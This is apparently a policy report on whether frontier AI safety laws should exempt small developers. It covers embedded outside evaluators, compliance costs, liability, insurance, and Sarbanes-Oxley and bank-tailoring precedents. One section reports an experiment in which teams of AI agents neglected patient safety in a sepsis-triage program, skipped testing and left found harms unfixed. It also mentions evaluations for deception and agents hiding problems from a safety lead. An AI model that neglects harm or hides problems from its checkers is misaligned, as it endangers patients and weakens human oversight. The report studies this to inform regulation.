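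Recent arrangements give an idea of the staff required. Anthropic has given six METR staff office space, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo studies whether models covertly work against their developers, and the team will look at one kind of risk in training, tests, internal use and the model's visible reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

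Apollo's pilot comes to 24 person-months over four months. In that time B's whole staff work 60 person-months and C's work 24. Six evaluators would be a small share of the people in A's office, but at C they would equal the staff in number. If each evaluator took up one day of staff time a week with questions and requests, that would use 3% of A's working time, 8% of B's and 20% of C's.

A small company would probably need fewer evaluators, though not in proportion to its size. Testing whether B's model can help somebody make a weapon takes about as long as testing D's, because the effort depends on the model. Reviewing how B makes decisions takes much less time than reviewing how D does. An auditor could interview all 15 of B's staff in two or three days, and would then know more about how B works than they could learn about D from a month of sampling.

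Record-keeping may be C's weak point. D's staff write memos because they cannot all meet, and an auditor can use those memos to see who knew what, and when. C's founders may decide to release a model in a conversation without recording it. Much of the technical evidence would still exist in training logs, code histories and chat messages. To record its decisions, C would have to start taking minutes, which takes little effort if the founders remember to do it and write down their disagreements.

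External evaluators also need access early in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. A small team would therefore have to let an evaluator in while the model is still training, when its few engineers have the least time to spare.

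Outside scrutiny at the large companies falls short of what Brundage and colleagues describe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but also judged their access much more restrictive than promised. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment of AI's help with the company's research, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

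Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, which can take back any authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would have to stand aside. The objection about authority is strongest against voluntary schemes, since Illinois law will require large developers to undergo an audit. The objection about social ties applies at least as much to small developers. Former OpenAI staff founded both SSI and Thinking Machines, and the people qualified to audit such start-ups may well be their founders' old colleagues.

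Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a simpler test of independence, under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. A small team short of cash may be tempted to pay an auditor in shares, which would break that rule.

In one respect, auditors may be freer to criticise small companies. An audit firm that depends on D's fees, or on D's goodwill for access to the most interesting models, has a reason to be lenient with D, but it can afford to lose B as a client. B may look for a more lenient auditor, however, and Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to stop developers from doing this. They also list the rapid growth of the auditing profession among the most urgent tasks. If ten small developers each needed a team like Apollo's, evaluators would have to find 60 more qualified people.

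### When AI agents do most of the work

A company like B would probably use AI agents for much of its coding and testing. The company and its officers would still hold its legal duties, since an agent cannot owe a duty or pay a fine. But several of the safeguards above depend on employees who notice problems, object to them, and talk to outsiders. It is unclear whether agents that take over employees' work would also do these things.

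*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that behave safely alone also do so in a team. In one experiment, either a single agent or a team of nine (a project manager and eight coders) wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. All the agents in a team ran on the same model. The experiment covered five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs of each arrangement per model.

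They gave the agents two goals that no program could meet together. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Treating 27 patients costs $108,000, or an average of $1,080 per patient, before counting the cost of the others. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and money, and the researchers scored safety as the share of sepsis cases caught.

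With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the teams scored 59 percentage points lower than the single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer that tests its model as a single agent, as a safety framework might require, could therefore learn little about how a team of the same agents would behave.

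The researchers explain much of the gap by diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Each coder worked on its own part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, so they found fewer of its failures. When an agent in a team did find a failure, it was less likely to try to fix it. On average across the five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. The gap shrank to 4 points after the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours explained the gap much less well on the news task, so diffusion of responsibility is probably only part of the explanation.

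Several obvious remedies did not reliably work on the sepsis task:

- The coders reviewed one another's work, with or without instructions to look for safety problems.
- The prompt told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system.
- Coders had to take any safety concern to the manager, who would decide what to do.

People in small companies tend to rely on these habits. The rule about taking concerns to the manager resembles the internal reporting channel that California requires of large developers. The rule probably failed because few of the coders were looking for problems, and a reporting channel is useful only after somebody has found one.

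Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better, though unevenly across models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out, before work began, what safety required of the whole system. Teams with both scored 32 points above the ordinary team on average. The document worked differently from the lead. It seems to have made each coder more cautious in its own part of the program, but it did not make agents test more or find more harm.

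This is encouraging for small developers, because B could give an agent that job at little cost, without hiring anyone. In a separate experiment on consulting proposals, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command also helped, at least with Opus 4.1, which had the clearest gap on that task. So an agent can apparently supply some of the separation between builders and checkers that a team of 15 struggles to provide.

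The evidence has limits that matter for a frontier developer. The experiments used only Claude models, in teams where every agent was cooperating. The remedies deal with neglect, and the researchers did not test whether a safety lead would catch an agent that was hiding something. The lead also ran on the same model as the coders, so it may share their blind spots. If B's agents run on the model that B is developing, that model would be checking its own safety.

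A human still has to review the checker's work. If each of B's 15 staff directs 40 agents, B has 600 agents at work, and one engineer who spent a 40-hour week reviewing them would have four minutes for each. The agents' logs contain every instruction and action, which would make them excellent material for an auditor, but no one at B could read more than a small sample. In practice the engineer would mostly read what the safety lead passed on to her. To find out whether B's checks worked, an auditor would have to search the logs for problems that the safety lead had missed or left out.

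## The arguments for and against exempting small developers

An anonymous reporting channel is a formality for C, so exempting it from that duty would lose nothing. Most people who want to exempt small developers argue from cost instead. Much of the cost of obeying a rule is the same for every company, so it takes a larger share of a small company's budget. Large companies keep a larger share of their budgets for research and hiring, and a rule meant to restrain the leading developers ends up protecting them from competition.

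### Fixed costs

Bradford (2004), in *Does Size Matter?*, traces fixed costs to several sources. A company has to learn that a rule exists and work out what it requires, which takes as long for a company of six people as for one of 4,000. A company selling shares to the public must prepare essentially the same disclosure document whether it raises $1 million or $100 million. Large firms also have an advantage in some variable costs, because they can hire someone who does nothing but file reports, while at a small firm the owner files them, less efficiently.

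If a set of frontier duties cost $5 million a year, it would take up 10% of a $50 million annual budget but 0.1% of a $5 billion one.

Bradford cites an estimate that American firms with fewer than 20 employees spent $6,975 per employee on federal rules in 2000, about 60% more than larger firms. He distrusts any single study of this kind, because firms have a political reason to exaggerate their costs and agencies have one to understate them. But most of the studies reach a similar result. *Regulation and small business*, a survey by Douglas and Land Pejoska for the Australian Treasury, also found a heavier relative burden on small businesses where a rule imposes the same requirements on all businesses.

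Small firms can sometimes reduce their compliance costs by buying a standard service from an outside provider. Bradford gives the example of a pension plan that one adviser designs and sells to many small employers, who share the cost of the design. An evaluator could similarly sell one set of tests to ten small developers.

### What frontier rules might cost

The few estimates of compliance costs for frontier AI are rough. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put the cost of the strictest requirements then under negotiation at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model, for models trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations. At 1.34%, compliance would cost about $270,000 for a model that cost as much as Arcee's Trinity Large, and about $1.2 million for one that took B's whole budget. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, and its estimates predate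 the final Act.

Official estimates of compliance work may be far too low. California estimated that complying with its new privacy rules on risk assessments would take 120 hours in the first year. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes a test in which language models played compliance officers at affected companies. Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 hours for the first year. These are chatbots' guesses about privacy rules, not frontier AI safety rules, but they suggest that reasonable estimates can differ widely.

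Outside scrutiny can be expensive. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 worth of tokens, which OpenAI paid for, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). A routine audit may cost less, since this incident was unusually serious. But the cost of reading agents' logs grows with the number of agents a company runs, even if it has few staff.

The table compares several such costs with the resources of the four invented developers. It shows dollar costs as shares of A's three-year spending, B's and C's budgets, and D's yearly revenue. The figures are based on a working year of 2,000 hours per person and a price of $25,000 a month for each evaluator.

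| Cost | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 580 hours of staff time | 0.7% of a year's work | 1.9% | 4.8% | 0.007% |
| $400,000 of tokens for an inquiry | 0.02% of its money | 0.4% | 13% | 0.002% |
| Six evaluators for four months ($600,000) | 0.03% | 0.7% | 20% | 0.003% |
| $5 million for all duties | 0.25% | 5.6% | 167% | 0.025% |

The fixed-cost argument is strong for C, which could not survive the full set of duties. A $5 million bill would be a significant expense for B, but B could probably pay it. A could pay it easily, yet A is the company that the American revenue tests exempt from the heavier duties.

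Some proposals assume that the developer is rich. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives two arguments for asking only a few developers to write them. The first is that frontier work takes so much money that those developers can absorb the cost. The second is that a regulator with few cases to read can review each one quickly and thoroughly, which is a reason for a narrow law even if every developer could afford to comply. Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, judged the most demanding parts of a draft of the European code mostly feasible "for big companies".

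### Protecting the incumbents

Writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that safety protocols, impact assessments and audits may be a minor burden for a company with hundreds of lawyers but are a heavy one for a company without a general counsel. A large company can pass the cost on to its customers or keep its product out of a state with a burdensome law, but a start-up usually can do neither. They cite a study that found profits fell by 12% at small companies and by less than 5% at large ones after Europe's privacy law took effect. They also worry that a small team forced to write assessments of catastrophic harm will neglect ordinary safety problems that affect more people.

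The privacy figures support the claim that uniform rules hurt small firms more. They are less useful against the frontier laws, which are not uniform. The first version of New York's RAISE Act, one of Perault and Ramaswamy's main targets, already excluded most start-ups through its $100 million spending test. Their argument is stronger against the other laws they discuss, such as Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which cover more ordinary uses of AI.

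Andreessen Horowitz makes money when start-ups grow, and it has invested in both SSI and Thinking Machines. An exemption for small developers would help companies it partly owns.

Research on other industries gives the argument some support. Chambers and McLaughlin, of the Mercatus Center, which generally favours lighter regulation, found that a 10% rise in the number of restrictions on an industry was associated with about 0.5% fewer small firms and no significant change in the number of large ones. The association is small and may not be causal.

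The cost of training frontier AI probably keeps out more competitors than the cost of compliance. A company that can pay at least $139 million for a training run of 10^26 operations is unlikely to give up over a few million dollars of testing and paperwork. Delay could matter more than money, since a start-up with one model and no sales loses a great deal if an evaluator takes three extra months, while incumbents have other products to sell in the meantime.

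### When an exemption pays

Economists call lighter duties for smaller firms tiering. *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (Brock and Evans, 1985) models a regulator that taxes firms to reduce the harm they do to others. Both the firms and the regulator spend money on collecting the tax, and some firms have better managers than others. When compliance costs large firms less relative to their size, tiered rules can, in some circumstances, leave somebody better off and nobody worse off than uniform rules would (a Pareto improvement). Whether a particular exemption is good policy depends on the size of the costs and harms involved.

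Bradford offers a simpler test. A rule should exempt a firm if applying the rule to that firm costs more than it achieves:

FC + f_c(Size) > f_b(Size)

FC is the fixed cost of compliance, f_c(Size) is the part of the cost that grows with the firm, and f_b(Size) is the benefit of regulating it. If the variable cost is α for each unit of size and the benefit is β, the condition becomes:

Size < FC / (β − α)

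Suppose that size means yearly revenue, the fixed cost of regulating a firm is $5 million, and each dollar of revenue adds one cent of cost and six cents of benefit. The net benefit is then five cents per dollar of revenue, so the cutoff is $5 million divided by 0.05, or $100 million. Regulating a firm with $50 million of revenue would cost $5.5 million and bring benefits of $3 million, so it should be exempt. For a firm with $500 million of revenue, the cost would be $10 million and the benefit $30 million.

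The cutoff is proportional to the fixed cost. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will run evaluations, compile transparency reports, watch for incidents and notify regulators. If this automation halved the fixed cost in the example, the cutoff would fall to $50 million, so a size exemption would need to shrink over time.

Bradford adds two qualifications that advocates of exemptions tend to leave out. First, exemptions cost money, because the regulator has to check who qualifies and firms go to trouble to stay below the line, so an exemption is worthwhile only if it saves more than it costs. Second, a rule that drives a small firm out of business can still be a good one. Bradford imagines five firms that would each spend 100 on compliance and produce a benefit of 90, so exempting all five looks right. If they merged, they could comply for 350 and produce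 a benefit of 450. Even if the merger cost 50, the benefit would exceed the total cost of 400. In AI, the equivalent might be B selling itself to D. That would be efficient by Bradford's reckoning, but it would also remove a competitor, which is what Perault and Ramaswamy fear.

Richard Pierce, a law professor who opposed special treatment for small firms in 1998, argued that such firms cause more than their share of the harms that regulation tries to prevent, and would do so even without exemptions. In his view, a rule is good if its benefits exceed its costs. Bradford replies that an exemption may make a good rule better. Even if Pierce is right about the harms, the benefit of regulating a firm shrinks towards zero as the firm gets smaller, while the fixed cost stays the same, so there must be some size below which regulating a firm costs more than the benefit it brings.

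Bradford's reply applies to the minimum wage, since a firm with no employees has nobody to underpay, but not to frontier AI if size is measured by revenue or staff. A has no revenue, yet a safety framework for its model could prevent about as much harm as one for D's model. If the benefit in the example were $30 million at every level of revenue, the fixed cost would never exceed it, and no revenue exemption would be worthwhile.

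Bradford's own advice on measuring size supports the same conclusion. He would measure size by whatever the rule's benefits grow with, such as the quantity of pollutant for an environmental rule, or by a cheaper proxy that closely tracks it. For a frontier law, that measure is how dangerous the model is. His argument therefore favours exempting weak models, even if D makes them. It also favours exempting C from a duty that would achieve nothing there, such as the anonymous channel, however capable C's model is.

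### Harm that does not shrink with the firm

CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) objects that both states' bills concentrate on large developers, although small ones can build influential and potentially risky models with similar capabilities. CCIA, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, is a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, so it has an obvious reason to object to rules that apply only to large companies. It also opposed both bills rather than asking for strict rules for everyone, and said that compulsory audits would add costs without improving safety. Still, developer B is the kind of company that CCIA describes.

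The essay *More on SB 53* makes the same point about California's law, though it opposes regulating developers of any size because it considers the risks small and the law not worth its cost. It accepts the practical case for the revenue threshold, which keeps the law from protecting incumbents against competition and might encourage new companies to attempt very large training runs. But it calls the threshold inconsistent with the law's purpose, since a model "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it", and attributes the exemption to coalition-building in the legislature.

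The essay adds two practical objections. A firm that nears the threshold has a reason to stop growing, and a large company can hand the regulated work to a small, exempt one. If D paid A to train a model and then licensed the model from A, A would be the frontier developer and would have only the light duties, as long as D did not control A and the fee did not push A's revenue over the threshold.

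The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *Reform the Regulatory Flexibility Act to Benefit New Firms* (2018) proposes replacing help for small firms with help for new ones. It suggests that Congress consider exempting companies less than two years old from most regulations. An exemption with a time limit does not discourage growth the way a size threshold does, but it is a poor fit for frontier AI. Thinking Machines built its first model in about nine months, so a team could train and release a dangerous model before its exemption ran out.

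Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53's limited scope, partly because disclosure lets the state learn before it imposes stricter rules. The libertarian think tank also worries that large developers' quarterly risk summaries will become box-ticking. If that happened at D, extending the duty to B would only create more pointless paperwork. Reason's argument is persuasive for duties of doubtful value, but the state will learn little about teams like B if it gathers information only from the largest companies.

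### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

If a law exempts a small developer from safety duties, people harmed by its model can still sue, and a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why this incentive works badly for firms with few assets. A firm is judgment-proof when it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. Because it can lose no more than it has, it treats any liability above its assets as if it were equal to them.

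If a developer has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, a precaution that halves that chance reduces the expected harm from $10 million to $5 million, so it is worth $5 million to society. The probabilities are invented, but $1 billion is California's threshold for catastrophic property damage. If the developer has $50 million in assets, it can't lose more than that, so the precaution reduces its own expected loss only from $500,000 to $250,000. It will refuse the precaution if it costs more than $250,000, even if it costs $1 million and would save society a net $4 million.

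In Shavell's notation, x is what a firm spends on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, h is the harm and y is the firm's assets. Society wants the firm to choose the x that minimises the first expression below, while a firm that cares only about money minimises the second:

x + p(x) × h

x + p(x) × min(y, h)

When the firm has less than h, the second expression gives too little weight to accidents. B would pay up to $450,000 for the precaution while it still has all $90 million, but only up to $50,000 if training its model left it with $10 million. C would pay up to $15,000.

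Weak liability also affects whether a firm takes the risk at all. The developer with $50 million faces an expected bill of $500,000 if it releases its model without the precaution. If it expects to earn $3 million from the release, it will go ahead, even though the expected harm is $10 million.

Large companies can be judgment-proof too if the harm is big enough. For a $100 billion catastrophe, the same precaution is worth $500 million to society, but if D had $30 billion in assets, it would value the precaution at only $150 million. Liability therefore gives D the full incentive to prevent a $1 billion accident but less than a third of the incentive it should have to prevent a $100 billion one.

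A developer's incentive to take precautions also depends on the type of liability. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose the precaution costs $400,000. Under strict liability, the developer with $50 million would save only $250,000 by taking the precaution, so it would not take it. Under negligence, it would avoid the whole expected bill of $500,000, so it would take the precaution. If the precaution cost $1 million, the developer would not take it under either rule.

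A negligence rule works only if courts can determine what reasonable care was. Nobody has settled that for frontier models, and a developer in California's lower tier does not have to publish a safety framework that a court could hold it to. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause, and it would face the same problem with small teams.

Shavell's model considers only financial motives. The founders of a small laboratory may also care a great deal about not killing people, and they may fear disgrace more than bankruptcy. But an exemption that relies on these motives gives no protection from founders who lack them.

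### Required assets and compulsory insurance

A law could require a developer to hold a minimum sum before it trains or releases a frontier model. Shavell objects that this shuts out firms that could pay for the expected harm they cause but not for the worst case. If the chance of $1 billion of harm is 1%, a firm needs $10 million to cover the expected harm. Requiring the full $1 billion would exclude almost every start-up, including many that ought to go ahead. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) proves that the best asset requirement in his model is always below the full harm.

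Compulsory insurance can admit poorer firms that an asset requirement would exclude. In one of Shavell's examples, an activity has a 10% chance of causing 100 units of harm, regardless of precautions, so the expected harm is 10. Some people would gain 5 from the activity and others 15, so only the second group should go ahead. Requiring assets of 50 deters the first group, because a 10% chance of losing 50 cancels their gain. But it also bars anyone who would gain 15 and has only 30. Compulsory insurance for the full 100 costs a premium of 10, which that person can afford, and it still deters those who would gain only 5.

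The developer with $50 million would pay $10 million a year to insure against the $1 billion accident, assuming a fair premium and an annual risk of 1%. If it took the precaution and the insurer could verify this, the premium would fall to $5 million. This saving equals the precaution's value to society, so insurance restores the full incentive to take it. C could not pay either premium from its own money. Shavell points out that a firm, unlike most individuals, may be able to borrow against its future profits. An investor who thought C's business worth more than the risk could therefore pay the premium.

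Few small developers would buy such a policy unless they had to. If a firm with $50 million buys $1 billion of cover, 95% of the premium goes towards losses that the firm could never be made to pay itself.

The effect of insurance on care depends on whether the insurer can see how careful the developer is. If it cannot, the premium does not reward care, and insurance may make the firm less careful than before. In another of Shavell's examples, a precaution costs 2.49 and cuts the chance of a 100-unit harm from 15% to 10%. It saves an uninsured person with 50 to lose an expected 2.5 (5% of 50), so she takes it. If she must first pay a premium of 5, she has only 45 left to lose, so the precaution saves her an expected 2.25 and she stops taking it.

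An insurer could check some of B's safeguards, such as whether two people must approve any copy of the weights, but it could not easily check whether the engineer who runs the safety tests is honest about a doubtful result. Requiring an independent audit as a condition of the policy would help, though B would have to pay for the audit as well as the premium.

Insurers also have no record of frontier catastrophes to base prices on. If the chance of the accident is 0.01% rather than 1%, the fair premium for $1 billion of cover is $100,000, which even C could pay. An insurer that did not know which figure was right would probably base its premium on 1% or refuse to sell.

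Shavell's results assume that care changes the chance of an accident. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, assumed instead that care changes the size of the harm, and found that it can then be best to ban judgment-proof parties from the activity altogether. Some AI precautions limit the size of the harm, such as the ability to withdraw a misbehaving model within minutes. Their result shows that a ban can be best in principle, but gives no reason to think that one would be right for any particular developer.

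### Pooled cover and richer partners

The American nuclear industry shows how an industry can cover accidents that no single insurer would. Under the Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957 and amended since, the operator of a large reactor buys private insurance up to a fixed sum. If an accident costs more, all the operators share the rest, up to a limit for each reactor.

A pool of ten frontier developers, each promising up to $100 million after an accident, would have $1 billion on paper. Developer B could not keep its promise, and Developer C's would be worth almost nothing. Reactor operators have power stations and paying customers, so they can usually raise the money after an accident. Small AI developers would have to pay in advance, which brings back the problem of setting a fair premium.

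A pool would also give its members a reason to inspect one another. D would want to know how A guarded its weights, since D would pay for part of any disaster. This scrutiny would be useful because it would come from people who understand the work. But it would also let the largest company inspect a rival and argue for raising the rival's dues or expelling it, so a pool could protect incumbents more effectively than any paperwork.

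Shavell also suggests making richer partners liable, along with the small firm, if they can control what it does. A's investors could insist on precautions, and would have more reason to if they stood to lose more than their stake. The same liability would deter D from using a small contractor for its riskiest training. However, investors would then charge more for their money or avoid small developers.

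### Rules set in advance

A law can also require precautions before anything goes wrong. Shavell observes that such rules directly address the weak incentive to take care, because a firm must follow them before it may carry on the activity. The requirements are the same whatever the firm's assets.

The judgment-proof problem is therefore an argument against size exemptions. The threat of a lawsuit gives D a strong reason to prevent all but the largest accidents, but gives B and C very little reason to do so. A law that exempts B and C from rules set in advance removes those rules for the developers that liability deters least.

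Defenders of exemptions can reply that a rule is only as good as the regulator's knowledge, a limit Shavell also stresses. Legislators know so little about which precautions work for frontier models that California lets companies design their own. Making B follow a procedure that suits D could use up money and attention that B would have spent on something better. This is a good reason to doubt particular duties for small teams, but a weaker objection to duties whose value does not depend on an organisation's size, such as an outside test of the model before release.

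Even good rules set in advance leave some risk of harm, and firms that follow them do not pay for that harm. Shavell notes that too many firms will therefore take up the activity, because each only has to follow the rules. Liability or insurance would still be needed to make a small developer consider whether its model is worth releasing at all.

Fines have the same weakness as damages. A company with $3 million is deterred no more by a $30 million fine than by a $3 million one. Shavell mentions prison as a threat that works on people with no assets, though it is costly to impose. An order blocking a release also works regardless of the company's assets, but it has to come before C publishes its weights.

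## Sectors that exempt small firms, and what happened

The frontier AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured the effects of their size exemptions. But lawmakers have exempted smaller firms from costly accounting, banking and employment rules for decades, and economists have studied some of the results.

### The auditor's check on company accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires the managers of a listed company to assess its internal controls, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as having one person approve a payment and another record it. An outside auditor must then check the managers' assessment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, repeatedly postponed both requirements for companies whose outside shareholders held less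 than $75 million of shares. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted those companies from the auditor's check.

The reason was cost. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* found that, among companies that filed reports on their internal controls in 2004, median audit fees were 1.14% of revenue for those worth up to $75 million and 0.13% for those worth more than $1 billion.

The $75 million line also let researchers compare companies just above and just below it, which are much alike apart from the duty. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, found that complying made reported earnings more conservative but imposed real costs, and on balance lowered the market value of small firms. In an early draft, Iliev estimated that the duty raised average yearly audit fees from $370,700 to $882,300, according to the abstract reproduced in Sequence Inc.'s *Audit fees and Sarbanes-Oxley*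 (2007).

Some of that was a start-up cost, since few auditors knew how to do the work at first, but the gap lasted. Jenny McCallen and three co-authors, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, compared companies with $25 million to $125 million of outside shares from 2004 to 2015. Those subject to the auditor's check paid 50% more in audit fees and had 25% higher overheads, but the researchers found no evidence that the check made the accounts more reliable. Companies that only assessed themselves were slightly more likely to admit weaknesses, and their admissions were no worse at predicting later corrections to the accounts.

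Newer figures show lower costs and more mixed results on quality. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report to Congress by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption. That would be about 0.2% of developer B's budget and 7% of developer C's. SEC figures for 2014 to 2016 show a yearly rate of material corrections of 2.5% for exempt companies and 2.7% for mid-sized companies that had the check. "Emerging growth companies", which get a separate exemption for up to five years after listing, had a rate of 4%, though they are also younger. In a non-representative sample of 100 corrections from 2022 and 2023, GAO found that 73% of the exempt companies admitted both ineffective controls and serious weaknesses, compared with 59% of the others.

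The check also often misses problems, since auditors had warned of bad controls at only 34% of companies whose accounts later proved unreliable, according to research that GAO cites.

On this evidence, exempting small listed companies saved them money and did little visible harm to investors. Researchers could tell because accounting errors are common and companies have to correct them in public, so there are thousands of cases to compare. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers and, so far, no catastrophes, so if exempting developer A were a bad idea, regulators would have no data like the SEC's correction rates to show them in time.

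A second exemption comes closer to A's situation. In 2020 the SEC exempted companies with up to $700 million of outside shares from the auditor's check if their revenue was under $100 million. The SEC had in mind firms such as biotechnology companies, which can spend investors' money for years before they sell anything. One exempt biotechnology company told GAO that losing the exemption would double its audit fees to $1 million and add $400,000 of internal costs. The argument for the exemption is that the company's money is better spent on research. But the exemption covers only the company's accounts, and it still needs a regulator's permission before it tests a drug on people. California's revenue threshold, by contrast, exempts A from the duties that address the danger of its product.

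### Staying under the line

Exemptions give firms a reason to stay small. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, compared exempt companies with similar ones that had already crossed the $75 million line. Companies above the line had little reason to drop just below it, because until the end of 2005 they could regain the exemption only by falling below $25 million in both outside shares and revenue for two years running. Using 6,946 company-years of data, the study measured how the difference between the two groups changed from 1999–2001, before the Act, to 2003–2005. After the Act, an exempt company's chance of still being under the line a year later rose by about 8.5 percentage points relative to the comparison group.

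The exempt companies invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares that outsiders held. They also timed their announcements. The SEC measured a company's size once a year, on the last trading day of the second fiscal quarter, and in that quarter these companies announced more bad news and lower earnings. *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* also found that companies near the size threshold temporarily depressed their market value in the quarter when it was measured. Gao and colleagues could not tell whether managers were saving their shareholders money or protecting themselves from scrutiny. Founders of an AI company might have either motive.

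Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, used the same behaviour to estimate what the rules cost. If firms avoid a threshold, a chart of firm sizes has a bulge just below it and a dip just above, which economists call bunching. A company that would naturally have $80 million of outside shares can keep its exemption by borrowing a little over $5 million to buy back shares. A company at $150 million would have to borrow so much that complying is cheaper. For some company in between, the two options cost the same, and its extra debt shows roughly what it would pay to escape the rules.

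Ewens and colleagues found that firms bunched at three thresholds ($25 million, $75 million and $700 million), and only in the years when each threshold was in force. Later estimates from this research, reported by Columbia Business School, put the cost of complying at 1.2% to 1.8% of market value for firms near the thresholds and 4.3% for the median listed company. At 1.2% to 1.8%, a company worth $75 million would pay roughly $0.9 million to $1.4 million in total. Economists disagree about how much bunching there was at the $75 million threshold, and it seems to have faded after 2010.

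The two studies differ on how companies stayed under the line. Gao and colleagues found that they cut investment, while Ewens and colleagues found that they mainly swapped shares for debt and left their operations alone. If Ewens and colleagues are right, the line did less damage to growth but was a worse measure of size, since a company could get under it without becoming smaller in practice.

Ewens and colleagues also tested the common complaint that regulation keeps start-ups off the stock market. In their model, removing all the estimated regulatory costs would have raised a venture-backed company's yearly chance of listing its shares from 0.95% to 1.4%. Those costs would account for about 7% of the fall in listings since 2000.

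Exemption thresholds can also rise. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to require the auditor's check only of companies with at least $2 billion of outside shares. According to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*, the share of companies in the lighter class would rise from 51.9% to 80.7%. The SEC would also average the share price over ten trading days, which would make it harder for companies to use one bad quarter-end to avoid the check. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected that Congress had designed emerging growth status to be temporary, and that the proposal would make light treatment the permanent default. Thresholds could rise in frontier AI too. California's revenue threshold rose fivefold during drafting, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the regulator raise its thresholds but not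 lower them.

### Silicon Valley Bank

After the 2008 financial crisis, American banks with at least $50 billion of assets faced stricter supervision, including tougher rules on capital and on holding assets they could sell quickly. Mid-sized banks complained that they were paying for rules meant for the largest Wall Street banks. In 2018 Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide what to require of banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Fed's 2019 "tailoring" rules put most of those banks in a tier with lighter requirements.

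Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors, roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, to a little over $200 billion in assets. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Customers withdrew about $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and California's regulator closed the bank the next day. It was then the second-biggest bank failure in American history (Semafor, *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank's collapse*).

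The Federal Reserve (2023) published its own review seven weeks later, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review blamed SVB's board and managers for failing to manage their risks. It found that the Fed's supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not made it fix problems quickly enough when they found them. It also concluded that the size-based tailoring approach and "a shift in the stance of supervisory policy" had got in the way of effective supervision (quoted in American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed*).

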